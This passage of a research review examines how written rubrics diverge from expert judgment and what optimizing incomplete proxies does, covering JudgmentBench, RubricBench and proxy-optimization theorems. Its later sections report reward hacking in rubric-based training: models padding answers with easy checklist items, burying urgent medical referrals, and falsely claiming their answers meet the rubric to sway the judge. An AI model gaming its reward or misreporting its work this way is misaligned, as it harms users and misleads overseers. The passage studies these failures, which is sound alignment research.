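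The correlation is not strong evidence. Many of the 28 tasks share texts or criteria, so they are not independent. In a related search covering 19 tasks, Spangher and colleagues tested about forty possible explanations, including the number of people and institutions involved. They say no single result from that search would survive a correction for testing so many.

They also asked two people to read texts that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria, and to say what they had in common. The readers often mentioned clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. People have ordinary words for these qualities, so the problem was not always a missing vocabulary. A reader cannot tell whether a story's ending is original without knowing what other people have written. The full model had trained on thousands of stories from the same forum, so it may have learned which ideas were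 overused.

### Choosing the best text

Spangher and colleagues had each model choose a winner from groups of competing texts, such as answers to the same question, because an AUC gap does not show how often the two models would choose different winners. They then compared how often each model's winner was one that people had chosen.

The full model did better on 13 of 16 tasks. Its success rate was 17 percentage points higher for citations, 11 points higher for paper acceptance and 6 points higher for story upvotes. When the models disagreed about stories, readers had preferred the full model's choice about 1.5 times as often as the other model's. A task with a small articulability gap could still have a substantial difference in success rates, because a small error matters more when the candidates are close. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, for example, accepted answers had a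 smaller gap than votes but a larger difference in success rates (7 points versus 1).

The researchers then made a similar comparison using text written by language models. For each prompt, they generated 18 responses by giving three models six sets of instructions, then added responses written by people. On average, the response that the full model ranked highest was at about the 70th percentile when ranked by the criteria. The response that the criteria ranked highest was at only about the 60th percentile when ranked by the full model.

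One prompt was for a story about a necromancer. The criteria model ranked highest a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had full marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model ranked highest a first-person account with no dialogue, which had full marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. Each model ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

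Nobody asked people which generated texts they preferred, so this test cannot show which model was right. If the full model had learned the criteria and something they leave out, one would expect this difference in percentiles. But the full model was trained on human-written texts, so its scores may be less reliable for machine-written ones. The test on existing decisions is much better evidence that the criteria leave out something people respond to.

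### What the recorded decisions can support

Even a perfect prediction of those decisions might not reveal what people want. Citations measure attention, which a paper can attract by being wrong about something important. Whether maintainers accept a code change depends on their priorities as well as the quality of the code. The criteria that predict citations agree only weakly with those that predict prizes, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Some of what a list of criteria fails to capture about citations may not matter to a prize jury.

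Spangher and colleagues trained one version of the full model on the text alone and another that also used the criterion scores, and they report whichever did better. This also favors the full model slightly, because the higher of two uncertain scores tends to be too high. The effect hardly matters for stories, where the versions scored 0.792 and 0.790. For paper acceptance they scored 0.777 and 0.747, and using the lower score would raise the articulated share from 61 to 68 percent.

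The size of the trained models could bias the results the other way. Llama-3.1-8B is small and old by late-2026 standards, and a stronger model might extract more from the texts and so widen the gap. Replacing it with a similarly sized model from another family changed the AUC by at most 0.007, but this does not test a much larger model. Movva found that a reward model with 8 billion parameters was barely more accurate than one with 3 billion on the largest dataset, which suggests that size alone may not help much.

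More training data clearly helps the full model. Spangher and colleagues tested this on answers that had won bounties, which are rewards that users offer for good answers. The model's AUC rose by about 0.03 each time they doubled the data, with no sign of leveling off. It had no reliable advantage over the criteria and spurious cues combined when trained on an eighth of the data, but with all the data it had a small, reliable advantage of 0.013 on one site and 0.006 on another.

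With little data, a list of named dimensions can even predict people's choices better than a less restricted model. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each of two options and condense those reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for movies. They then tried to learn each participant's preferences from their choices, in two experiments with 450 and 449 participants. Steering the model toward the named dimensions improved its predictions of choices it had not seen. Letting participants correct what the model had inferred about them improved the predictions further.

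The named dimensions covered only about 14 to 17 percent of the variation in the options' embeddings. This figure measures how the options differ, not how much of people's preferences the dimensions explained. Ignoring most of the differences helped, because one person's choices contain too little information to show which of thousands of differences mattered. Similarly, a law firm with three senior lawyers and forty graded memos might do better with a short list of dimensions, even if a model trained on a million memos would reveal a large gap between that list and what the lawyers want.

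### The same words with a different reader

The measured gap also depends on which model applies the criteria. Spangher and colleagues gave the same 45 criteria for stories to five language models. Program checks alone reached an AUC of 0.612. Adding the criteria raised it to 0.660 when Gemma-4-31B did the scoring, but only to 0.619 when the weaker Llama-3.1-8B did.

The difference was larger for jokes, where the same two readers reached 0.752 and 0.679. Some of it may be because the researchers had used Gemma to develop the criteria. On other tasks the reader mattered less, and combining the scores of seven readers added at most 0.005 on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. They conclude that a weak reader does not explain the gaps. That is reasonable for the readers they tested, but a reader who understood the forum much better might get more from the same list.

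Their criteria for stories include "micro-tension keeps pages turning", which readers can apply only if they already have a sense of what makes people keep reading. "Gripping" also depends on a judgment that the word does not explain. If a reader shares the forum's taste, that one word might predict upvotes well, and the articulability gap would be small. But a reader with different taste could apply the word just as carefully and predict badly.

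The size of an articulability gap therefore depends on the preference, the list of criteria and the reader of that list. As language models learn more about what people like, the gap may shrink even if nobody adds a criterion. If the law firm's grader had read ten thousand of the firm's memos, it might be able to apply "well judged" as a criterion, though the trainee could not.

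## Where written rubrics and expert judgment come apart

People who write rubrics usually try to avoid criteria like "well judged". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, says that graders should be able to check each criterion separately and reproducibly. Such a rubric is easy to inspect, but it may not rank work the way experts do.

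### How people and models write and score rubrics

Experts wrote some of the largest collections of rubrics by hand. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Hiring experts to do this is so expensive that many developers have a language model write the criteria instead, from the request alone or by comparing good answers with bad ones. Others have experts correct a model's draft.

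The writers also decide how much each criterion counts. BigLaw Bench, a collection of legal tasks from the legal software company Harvey, awards points for substance, structure and style, and subtracts points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material. In a sample of 30 tasks, the rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria. The grader records which elements an answer contains and how often each fault occurs:

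score = points earned − points deducted

### The case for scoring by criterion

An itemized score gives people something specific to dispute. If a memo loses two points for citing the wrong clause, the associate can open the contract and check. A partner reviewing fifty scored memos can see that associates keep losing points on the same item, or that one grader never gives points for it.

Rubrics can also make graders more consistent by directing them all to the same properties. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which language models drafted rubrics and experts corrected them once. Sharing these rubrics significantly improved agreement between human graders.

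Training results also favor rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues reported gains in medicine. Yang and colleagues, who built JudgmentBench, cite a study of instruction following in which training on checklists worked better than training on a reward model learned from preferences. They caution that much of the research on rubric training comes from fields with unusually clear reference answers, which law often lacks. A model may also learn during training to score well on the rubric without giving better answers.

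### An older debate about marking essays

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that breaking a judgment into preset criteria can distort grades. A teacher may find an essay brilliant even though it is not outstanding on each criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. While reading, the teacher may also notice an important quality that the criteria omit. Counting that quality would be unfair to students who worked to the published criteria, but ignoring it would mean giving a grade the teacher believes is wrong.

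The psychologist Samuel Messick used the term "construct underrepresentation" for tests too narrow to cover what they should measure. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, apply the idea to creative writing and claim that any rubric with a finite number of dimensions must in principle be too narrow. That claim is too strong, because even a short list of features can reproduce a whole ranking if the features don't have to be ones people can recognize. Messick also warned of the opposite error, "construct-irrelevant variance", in which something irrelevant affects the scores, such as neat handwriting in a history exam.

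In 2004, the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed replacing marking with comparative judgment, in which graders only say which of two pieces of work is better overall. A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry then turns their choices into a scale. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports his argument that adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to favor reliability over validity, so graders may agree with each other but measure the wrong thing.

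Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 judges compare 564 geography essays and obtained a ranking with a reliability of 0.97. However, a computer chose the pairs based on the results of earlier comparisons, and later research suggests that this inflates reliability. The judges also may not have been relying on qualities missing from the mark scheme. *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays* (Whitehouse, 2012) found that judges described the knowledge in the essays largely in the language of the mark scheme and the official assessment objectives.

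England's exam regulator, Ofqual, later tested the methods side by side. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin had examiners either mark 60 answers to each of three history questions, rank them by overall quality or compare them in pairs. The three methods produced very similar orders. The average correlation between individual examiners and the principal examiner was 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, which is not a significant difference. But the examiners who ranked and compared answers had a day's training and a diagram of what makes a good answer, so they were using looser criteria, and the study doesn't show how examiners judge without any.

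Comparative judgment may owe much of its success to the number of people involved. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher) simulated comparisons from the marks that 17 examiners had given to a set of English essays, letting the essay with the higher mark win. The simulated comparisons predicted students' results on related tests at least as well as real comparisons did. Real comparisons were about as accurate as having two people mark each essay, but took 23.5 minutes per essay, compared with 14 for double marking.

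### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

JudgmentBench tests both methods with the same experts on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, such as revising an indemnification clause to favor the client. Since there is no agreed measure of quality for such work, they created differences in quality by instructing a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to produce answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance.

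They generated 50 answers per level for each task, so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad answer. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three on the expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

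| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer in individual judgments | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred the higher-level answer or gave it a higher score, with tied scores counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

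At the median speed, comparing all three pairs takes about 6 minutes and scoring three answers takes about 14. Comparing is faster only when there are few answers, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which would take 86 minutes to compare, whereas scoring ten answers would take 47. To save time, a firm with many memos would have to compare only some of the pairs.

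### Why one measure shows a much larger gap

Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments before calculating the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They had an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. Pooling turns a modest tendency in individual judgments into a nearly perfect order. If each of 17 lawyers independently has a 66.9 percent chance of choosing the higher-level answer, a majority will choose it about 93 percent of the time. The pooled comparisons put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 97 percent of tasks.

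Pooling helped the rubric scores much less, because adding graders cannot correct a rubric that tends to give two levels similar scores or score the worse one higher. Pooled rubric scores ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" in only 57 percent of tasks.

The rank correlation is more relevant to a benchmark with many graders, while the win rate is more useful to a firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two memos. By the win rate, a single comparison disagreed with the intended order a third of the time.

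The individual criteria rarely distinguished the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared "excellent" with "intermediate" answers one positive criterion at a time, the scores were equal in 75 percent of cases. The excellent answer scored higher in 14 percent and lower in 11 percent. In five rubrics they examined closely, four-fifths of the items concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness.

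Itemized scores let Yang and colleagues diagnose a problem with one of their automated graders, GPT-5.4. From the lowest level to the highest, it awarded more points on average (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), so the average totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. GPT-5.4 scored "excellent" above "intermediate" in only 37 percent of tasks, but this rose to 83 percent when the deductions were left out. Overall preferences alone would not have shown that the deductions were the cause.

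### Length, prompts and other explanations

In 99.3 percent of the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one. A judge who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost perfectly and easily outscored the lawyers.

To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but a new version of the weaker answer was now longer than it. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. Yang and colleagues interpret this with a simple model, in which L is the part of the advantage that goes with length and Q is the rest:

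before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, which leaves Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66 percent of the original advantage above chance, though the uncertainty range is wide, roughly 43 to 94 percent.

Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful analysis. The model also assumes that the new version differed from the old one only in length, although rewriting may have improved it in other ways. But if the model is right, lawyers comparing answers of equal length would choose the excellent one only 57 percent of the time, close to the rubric's 54 percent, and length may also have raised the rubric scores.

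The intended order is also a debatable standard. Yang and colleagues created the levels by prompting, and when GPT-5.4 checked the result, it chose "excellent" over "good" answers only 69 times out of 100. All six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo might be thorough but unclear. GPT-5.4 also did better with comparisons than with rubrics on answers of mixed quality (0.58 to 0.45), but no lawyers judged those answers.

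Comparisons may have had the advantage because the lawyers recognized qualities that are hard to put into words, because these particular rubrics were poor, or because people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. The study's design cannot separate these possibilities. It does provide some evidence against relying too heavily on the first explanation, because Yang and colleagues named all six qualities in the prompt that produced the differences. People therefore had at least rough words for these qualities, although a grader might still struggle to apply a word like "nuance".

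Tacit expertise also poorly explains the results by experience. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, who should have the most tacit expertise, had a win rate of 55.7 percent with comparisons and 50.6 percent with rubrics. Those with three years or less had win rates of 74.6 and 64.9 percent. The groups were small, with only three people in the junior one. The veterans may also have been less impressed by length, so their lower win rates could reflect better judgment.

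### Rubrics by people and by models

Changing the rubric can greatly change how often a language model's judgments match people's. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen a winner, covering chat, coding, science, safety and following instructions. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. Language models then judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the annotators' rubric. The table shows how often three of these models agreed with the human choice.

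| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven models, human rubrics were better than the models' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues sampled more rubrics from Gemini 3 Flash, it stayed at about 57 percent, but two randomly chosen human criteria were enough to reach 75 percent. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

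The model-written rubrics often missed the point of the request. In one example, a user asked for code that would convert database queries from one language to another and "handle all the cases", which is not feasible. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge this and define what it would support. The model's rubric required particular programming tools that the user never mentioned. It therefore favored a response that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that acknowledged its limits.

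Five methods for generating rubrics recovered 26 to 54 percent of the human annotators' criteria. Between 54 and 76 percent of the criteria the methods produced matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some may be sensible criteria that the annotators left out.

The selection of pairs helps explain why written criteria did so much better in RubricBench than in JudgmentBench. Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult pairs, including ones in which the rejected response was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least one and a half times as long as the preferred one. Overall impressions are likely to mislead a judge in such cases. In JudgmentBench, a judge who simply chose the longer response would nearly always have picked the intended one, so neither benchmark shows which method is better for ordinary work. But RubricBench does show that people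 could write criteria, before seeing any responses, that predicted most of the preferences in these difficult cases.

### When a rubric does not pick a winner

Even if a rubric lists everything relevant and every grader applies it the same way, it may not settle which answer is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Response A says to walk or take the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria but no weights, so the last two columns show two possible sets:

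| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The first weights give A 0.70 and B 0.30, and the second weights reverse the result. More generally, if s is the combined weight of the top two criteria, A scores s and B scores 1 − s, so A wins only if s is greater than one half. Equal weights produce a tie, but choosing them is also a decision about what matters.

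Pan and colleagues say that a rubric supports a verdict only if every set of weights it allows gives the same winner, so it does not have to fix the weights exactly. For example, if this rubric required only that naming options and mentioning cost together count for at least 60 percent, A would always win.

Language models often pick a winner between two responses even when instructed not to. Pan and colleagues told six models which response was better on each of five criteria and instructed them to withhold a verdict if each response was better on at least one. All six models got every clear case right, but they picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. When a model chose the same response whichever came first, it always chose the one that won more criteria, although the instructions had forbidden majority voting.

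Models that reasoned before answering broke this rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, but few rubrics include such a rule. When Pan and colleagues left the trade-offs unspecified, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials with conflicting criteria. In 119 of these, its answer left out the assumption that had settled the conflict, so a reader could easily think the verdict followed from the rubric.

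### Telling the failures apart

If scores from the law firm's rubric differ from its senior lawyers' judgments, the rubric may be missing criteria, its criteria may be applied loosely, or their weights may be unstated. The firm can investigate by having the lawyers fill in the rubric themselves.

If experts prefer one memo to another but score it no higher on any criterion, no set of positive weights can put it ahead. The rubric is probably missing a criterion, though it may be one that people have words for.

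If the lawyers' own scores put the second memo ahead but the usual grader's scores do not, the lawyers and the grader are applying the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues measured such differences in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. In 2,707 judgments, the person's own scores and the average of the other three people's scores each clearly favored one response, though not always the same one. The person's overall preference contradicted their own scores in 0.6 percent of these judgments and the other people's average scores in 28.8 percent.

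Part of that difference may come from a halo effect, in which people who like a response overall also rate its individual qualities higher. Their scores would then match their preferences even if the list omitted what they liked. To reduce this risk, the firm could have the lawyers score the memos some weeks before comparing them.

Graders can also misapply a criterion they understand. In RubricBench, one model identified that a response lacked the complete, reusable code the human rubric required, but still chose it because it explained the problem better. Adding criteria would not fix this, but the firm could make some requirements mandatory and enforce them with a program.

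The weights matter when each memo wins on some criteria, which may be fairly uncommon. Pan and colleagues examined 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, in which people judged pairs of chatbots on four criteria and overall. In 78 percent of the comparisons, one chatbot was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so no positive weights could change the winner. The halo effect may inflate this figure too.

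When the criteria conflict, a few examples may not be enough to find the right weights. Pan and colleagues inferred weights for 80 people in MultiPref from up to four earlier choices each. These weights determined a choice in 110 further comparisons. The person had a clear overall preference in 106 of those, and the choice was wrong in 16 of the 106. Some of these people may have changed their trade-offs between requests, or responded to something other than the three listed criteria.

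## What optimization does to the features left unnamed

So far the law firm has used its rubric to grade memos that associates had already written. Associates who identify the right clause also tend to write clearly, so a high score on the named features is a sign that the unnamed ones are good too. This may no longer hold once somebody writes memos to maximize their score. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained to score points in a boat-racing video game. Points may be a fair measure of how well people race when they are trying to win, but the system learned to score by circling a group of targets and never finished the race.

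The points were a proxy, a measurable objective that developers optimize a system for instead of what people want. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples, such as measuring test scores when we care about education, or counting steps when we care about health. The harm a proxy does depends largely on what happens to the things it leaves out.

### Ten hours and two attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. The person's value U depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. The robot's objective, the proxy, depends on only J of these attributes (J < L) and rises with each one it includes. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step until the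 proxy is as high as possible.

Suppose an associate has ten hours to write a memo and spends *a* hours on legal analysis and *b* hours on readability. The firm's rubric covers only analysis. The memo's true value is √*a* + √*b*, so the first hour on either task adds more than the tenth.

| Hours on analysis (named) | Hours on readability (unnamed) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
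| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

An associate who starts with one hour on each task and then puts the eight spare hours into analysis doubles the memo's value. The tenth hour of analysis has to come out of readability, and the value drops to 3.16. A firm that checked only the early results would conclude that its rubric was working.

The same reasoning proves Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. As long as an unnamed attribute is above its floor, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named one. So if the attributes converge to fixed values, every unnamed one must converge to its floor.

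The worst outcome in this example is tolerable, since a memo with no time spent on readability is still worth more than the one the associate started with. If the value is ln a + ln b instead, an even split gives 3.22. Leaving a hundredth of an hour for readability gives −2.30, leaving a ten-thousandth gives −6.91, and the value falls without limit as b approaches zero. A logarithm suits things people cannot do without, like the food King Midas lost when everything he touched turned to gold.

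### Conditions for unlimited loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem says when an incomplete proxy is certain to do this kind of damage. Pick any level of value u, however low. Optimization eventually pushes the value below u if two conditions hold:

1. The possible states with a value of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
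2. At least one unnamed attribute has a low enough floor.

This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimizes it. If the first condition fails for some u, the robot can fully optimize at least one incomplete proxy without the value staying below u.

Diminishing returns are usually enough to satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value it provides per unit of resources. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, provided that value and resource use are both sums of separate terms and the resources needed for a further unit of an attribute never approach zero. Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the proxy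 includes only two of these. In their simulation, total value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two the proxy included.

The theorem assumes that more of a named attribute can always raise the proxy score. A rubric with yes-or-no criteria violates this assumption, because its score stops rising once an answer meets them all. An associate who has earned full marks after six hours has no reason to take time away from readability, but also has no reason to spend the other four hours on it. The theorem therefore applies best to rubrics that are hard to satisfy completely.

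### When an omission is harmless

Leaving an attribute out does no harm if it does not compete with the named ones for resources. If the firm had an editor with separate hours, associates could spend all ten of their own hours on analysis without making the memos less readable. The model excludes this case because it assumes that every attribute draws on the same limited resources.

An omission is also harmless if the unnamed attribute rises with the named ones. If each hour of analysis also improved readability as much as half an hour of editing, the value would be √a + √(a/2), which keeps rising until the associate has used all ten hours. However, this relationship has to hold for the memos that optimization produces, and the firm may have observed it only in ordinary ones. For example, further analysis might clarify a two-page memo but make a twenty-page one unreadable.

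### Rewarding what is present

To train a model on rubrics, developers have it write several answers to each prompt, use a judge model to score them against a rubric, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way on medical and scientific questions. They wanted to separate two ways a score can rise without the answers improving. The judge may credit criteria an answer does not meet, or answers may meet the criteria but get worse in other ways.

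Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit, to detect the judge's mistakes. When a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers in the medical training, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic.

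A better judge helped much less with the second problem. When the three models used the rubric to compare medical answers, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. This resembles the associate's ten hours, because a longer list of facts leaves less room for a short, focused answer.

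Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' structure may explain this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that penalize unwanted content or require the judge to check whether a claim is true had only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

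The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, models did the judging, and each configuration had a single training run. The neglected qualities are also easy to name in a rubric, as "concise" and "relevant" are. The result therefore shows what happens when a rubric leaves out a quality people could have named, but it is little evidence about qualities that nobody can describe.

### Making up for the criterion that matters

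*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

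In a rubric with thirty equally weighted criteria, sending a patient to the emergency room earns a thirtieth of the score, the same as a reminder to drink water. The reminder takes almost no clinical judgment, so a model can skip the difficult decision about emergency care and recover the points with easy advice. The researchers checked this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

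They then kept every criterion word for word but put the criteria into groups, and a group earned credit only if all of its criteria held. If the criteria are independent, improving the chance of meeting one of them pays off in proportion to:

weight of the group × probability that the answer meets the rest of the group

Suppose three criteria have a combined weight of 0.3. In a plain sum with equal weights, meeting each one always adds 0.1. If they are grouped so that an answer earns the 0.3 only by meeting all three, the value of meeting one depends on the other two. If the answer has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of the others, meeting the third adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.243, on average. If those chances are 10 percent, it adds only 0.003, so meeting an easy criterion gains little when the answer will probably fail the rest of the group.

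Grouping raised the score on the physician criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. Having the judge give one score for the whole checklist did slightly better, at 36.7. Making the answers 42 percent shorter hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the decline. Because these experiments changed one thing at a time, they show that the way a rubric combines its verdicts matters. But most of the loss remained, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of it. The untrained model also sets a low standard on this measure, because its cautious answers met few of the more detailed criteria.

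On comparable measures, plain rubric training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved. Perhaps the qualities the writing rubrics left out improved along with those they included.

Models can also learn to influence the judge by making claims about their own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained with a rubric increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the prompt had requested. Late in training, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2 percent of cases, so the scores no longer distinguished those answers.

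Training on people's choices does not avoid these problems. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs defects in rubrics before training, cites earlier research in which optimizing a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more reliable reward model.

### Naming everything, with the wrong trade-offs

Suppose the firm adds readability to its rubric and scores memos by 0.51a + 0.49b. An even split of the ten hours scores 5.0, but ten hours of analysis scores 5.1. So the associate again spends no time on readability, and the value is 3.16, the same as when readability wasn't in the rubric.

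Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this. They credit Neth with the objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave attributes out. Their theorem covers proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade those attributes off differently than people do. If the possible states are bounded, optimizing some such proxy leads to the state people like least among those where improving one attribute means worsening another. How bad that state is depends on which states are possible. In the memo example, it is worth 3.16, which the firm could accept.

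They also argue that developers can't ensure safety by testing how closely a proxy agrees with human values. In one example, an AI system sets two railway switches, which allows four outcomes. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a collision, at 0. A proxy could match the first three values but give the collision a 1, and a system that maximized the proxy would then cause the collision. With a million possible outcomes, a proxy could agree with people on 999,999 of them and still lead to the worst one. Cross and colleagues prove that when outcomes vary continuously, such a proxy exists for any test that allows some disagreement, however strict the test is.

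These theorems show that disastrous proxies exist, but they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. The proof for continuous outcomes takes a nearly accurate proxy and adds a narrow spike at the worst possible outcome, a construction that Cross and colleagues admit is not particularly natural. The theorems also assume unlimited optimization. They do establish that good average agreement on sampled cases, such as a high AUC, cannot by itself guarantee that a proxy is safe to maximize.

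Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a safe objective would have to contain. Their agent knows its environment very well and maximizes a proxy that depends only on outcomes and that designers fixed in advance. If its average performance is to reach a safety threshold V, then:

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

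Here v is roughly how well an agent would do by maximizing an arbitrary objective, and D measures in bits how far apart V and v are. The chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome is at most p. Because p is small, designers must rank a great many outcomes instead of describing one good one, in case most prove impossible. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is far more than any rubric contains, though not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice, because they think specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

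The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values clearly violate this assumption, and named features are useful because a phrase such as "nobody gets hurt" covers an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with identical values, but they still assume that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of any other. The bound is therefore a weak guide to how much people would have to specify.

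### Stopping early

These theorems all concern agents that optimize a fixed proxy very thoroughly, so one response is to optimize less. An associate who stopped after nine hours of analysis and one of editing would deliver a memo worth 4. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behavior if the optimization is gentle enough. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which choose from, say, the top tenth of options instead of always taking the best. In their test on generated text, Spangher and colleagues chose one of 22 stories for a prompt, which is also much gentler than hundreds of training steps.

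It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, because the proxy keeps rising after the value has started to fall. As a warning signal, Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In their experiments, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked. But those judges applied the same rubric, so the signal may miss damage to qualities the rubric omits.

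*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. It too measures success mainly by comparing the training judge with a stronger one. Another common precaution is to penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the penalty restored the score on the physician criteria only when it was strong enough to nearly stop the model from learning.

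### Protecting or revising what the proxy omits

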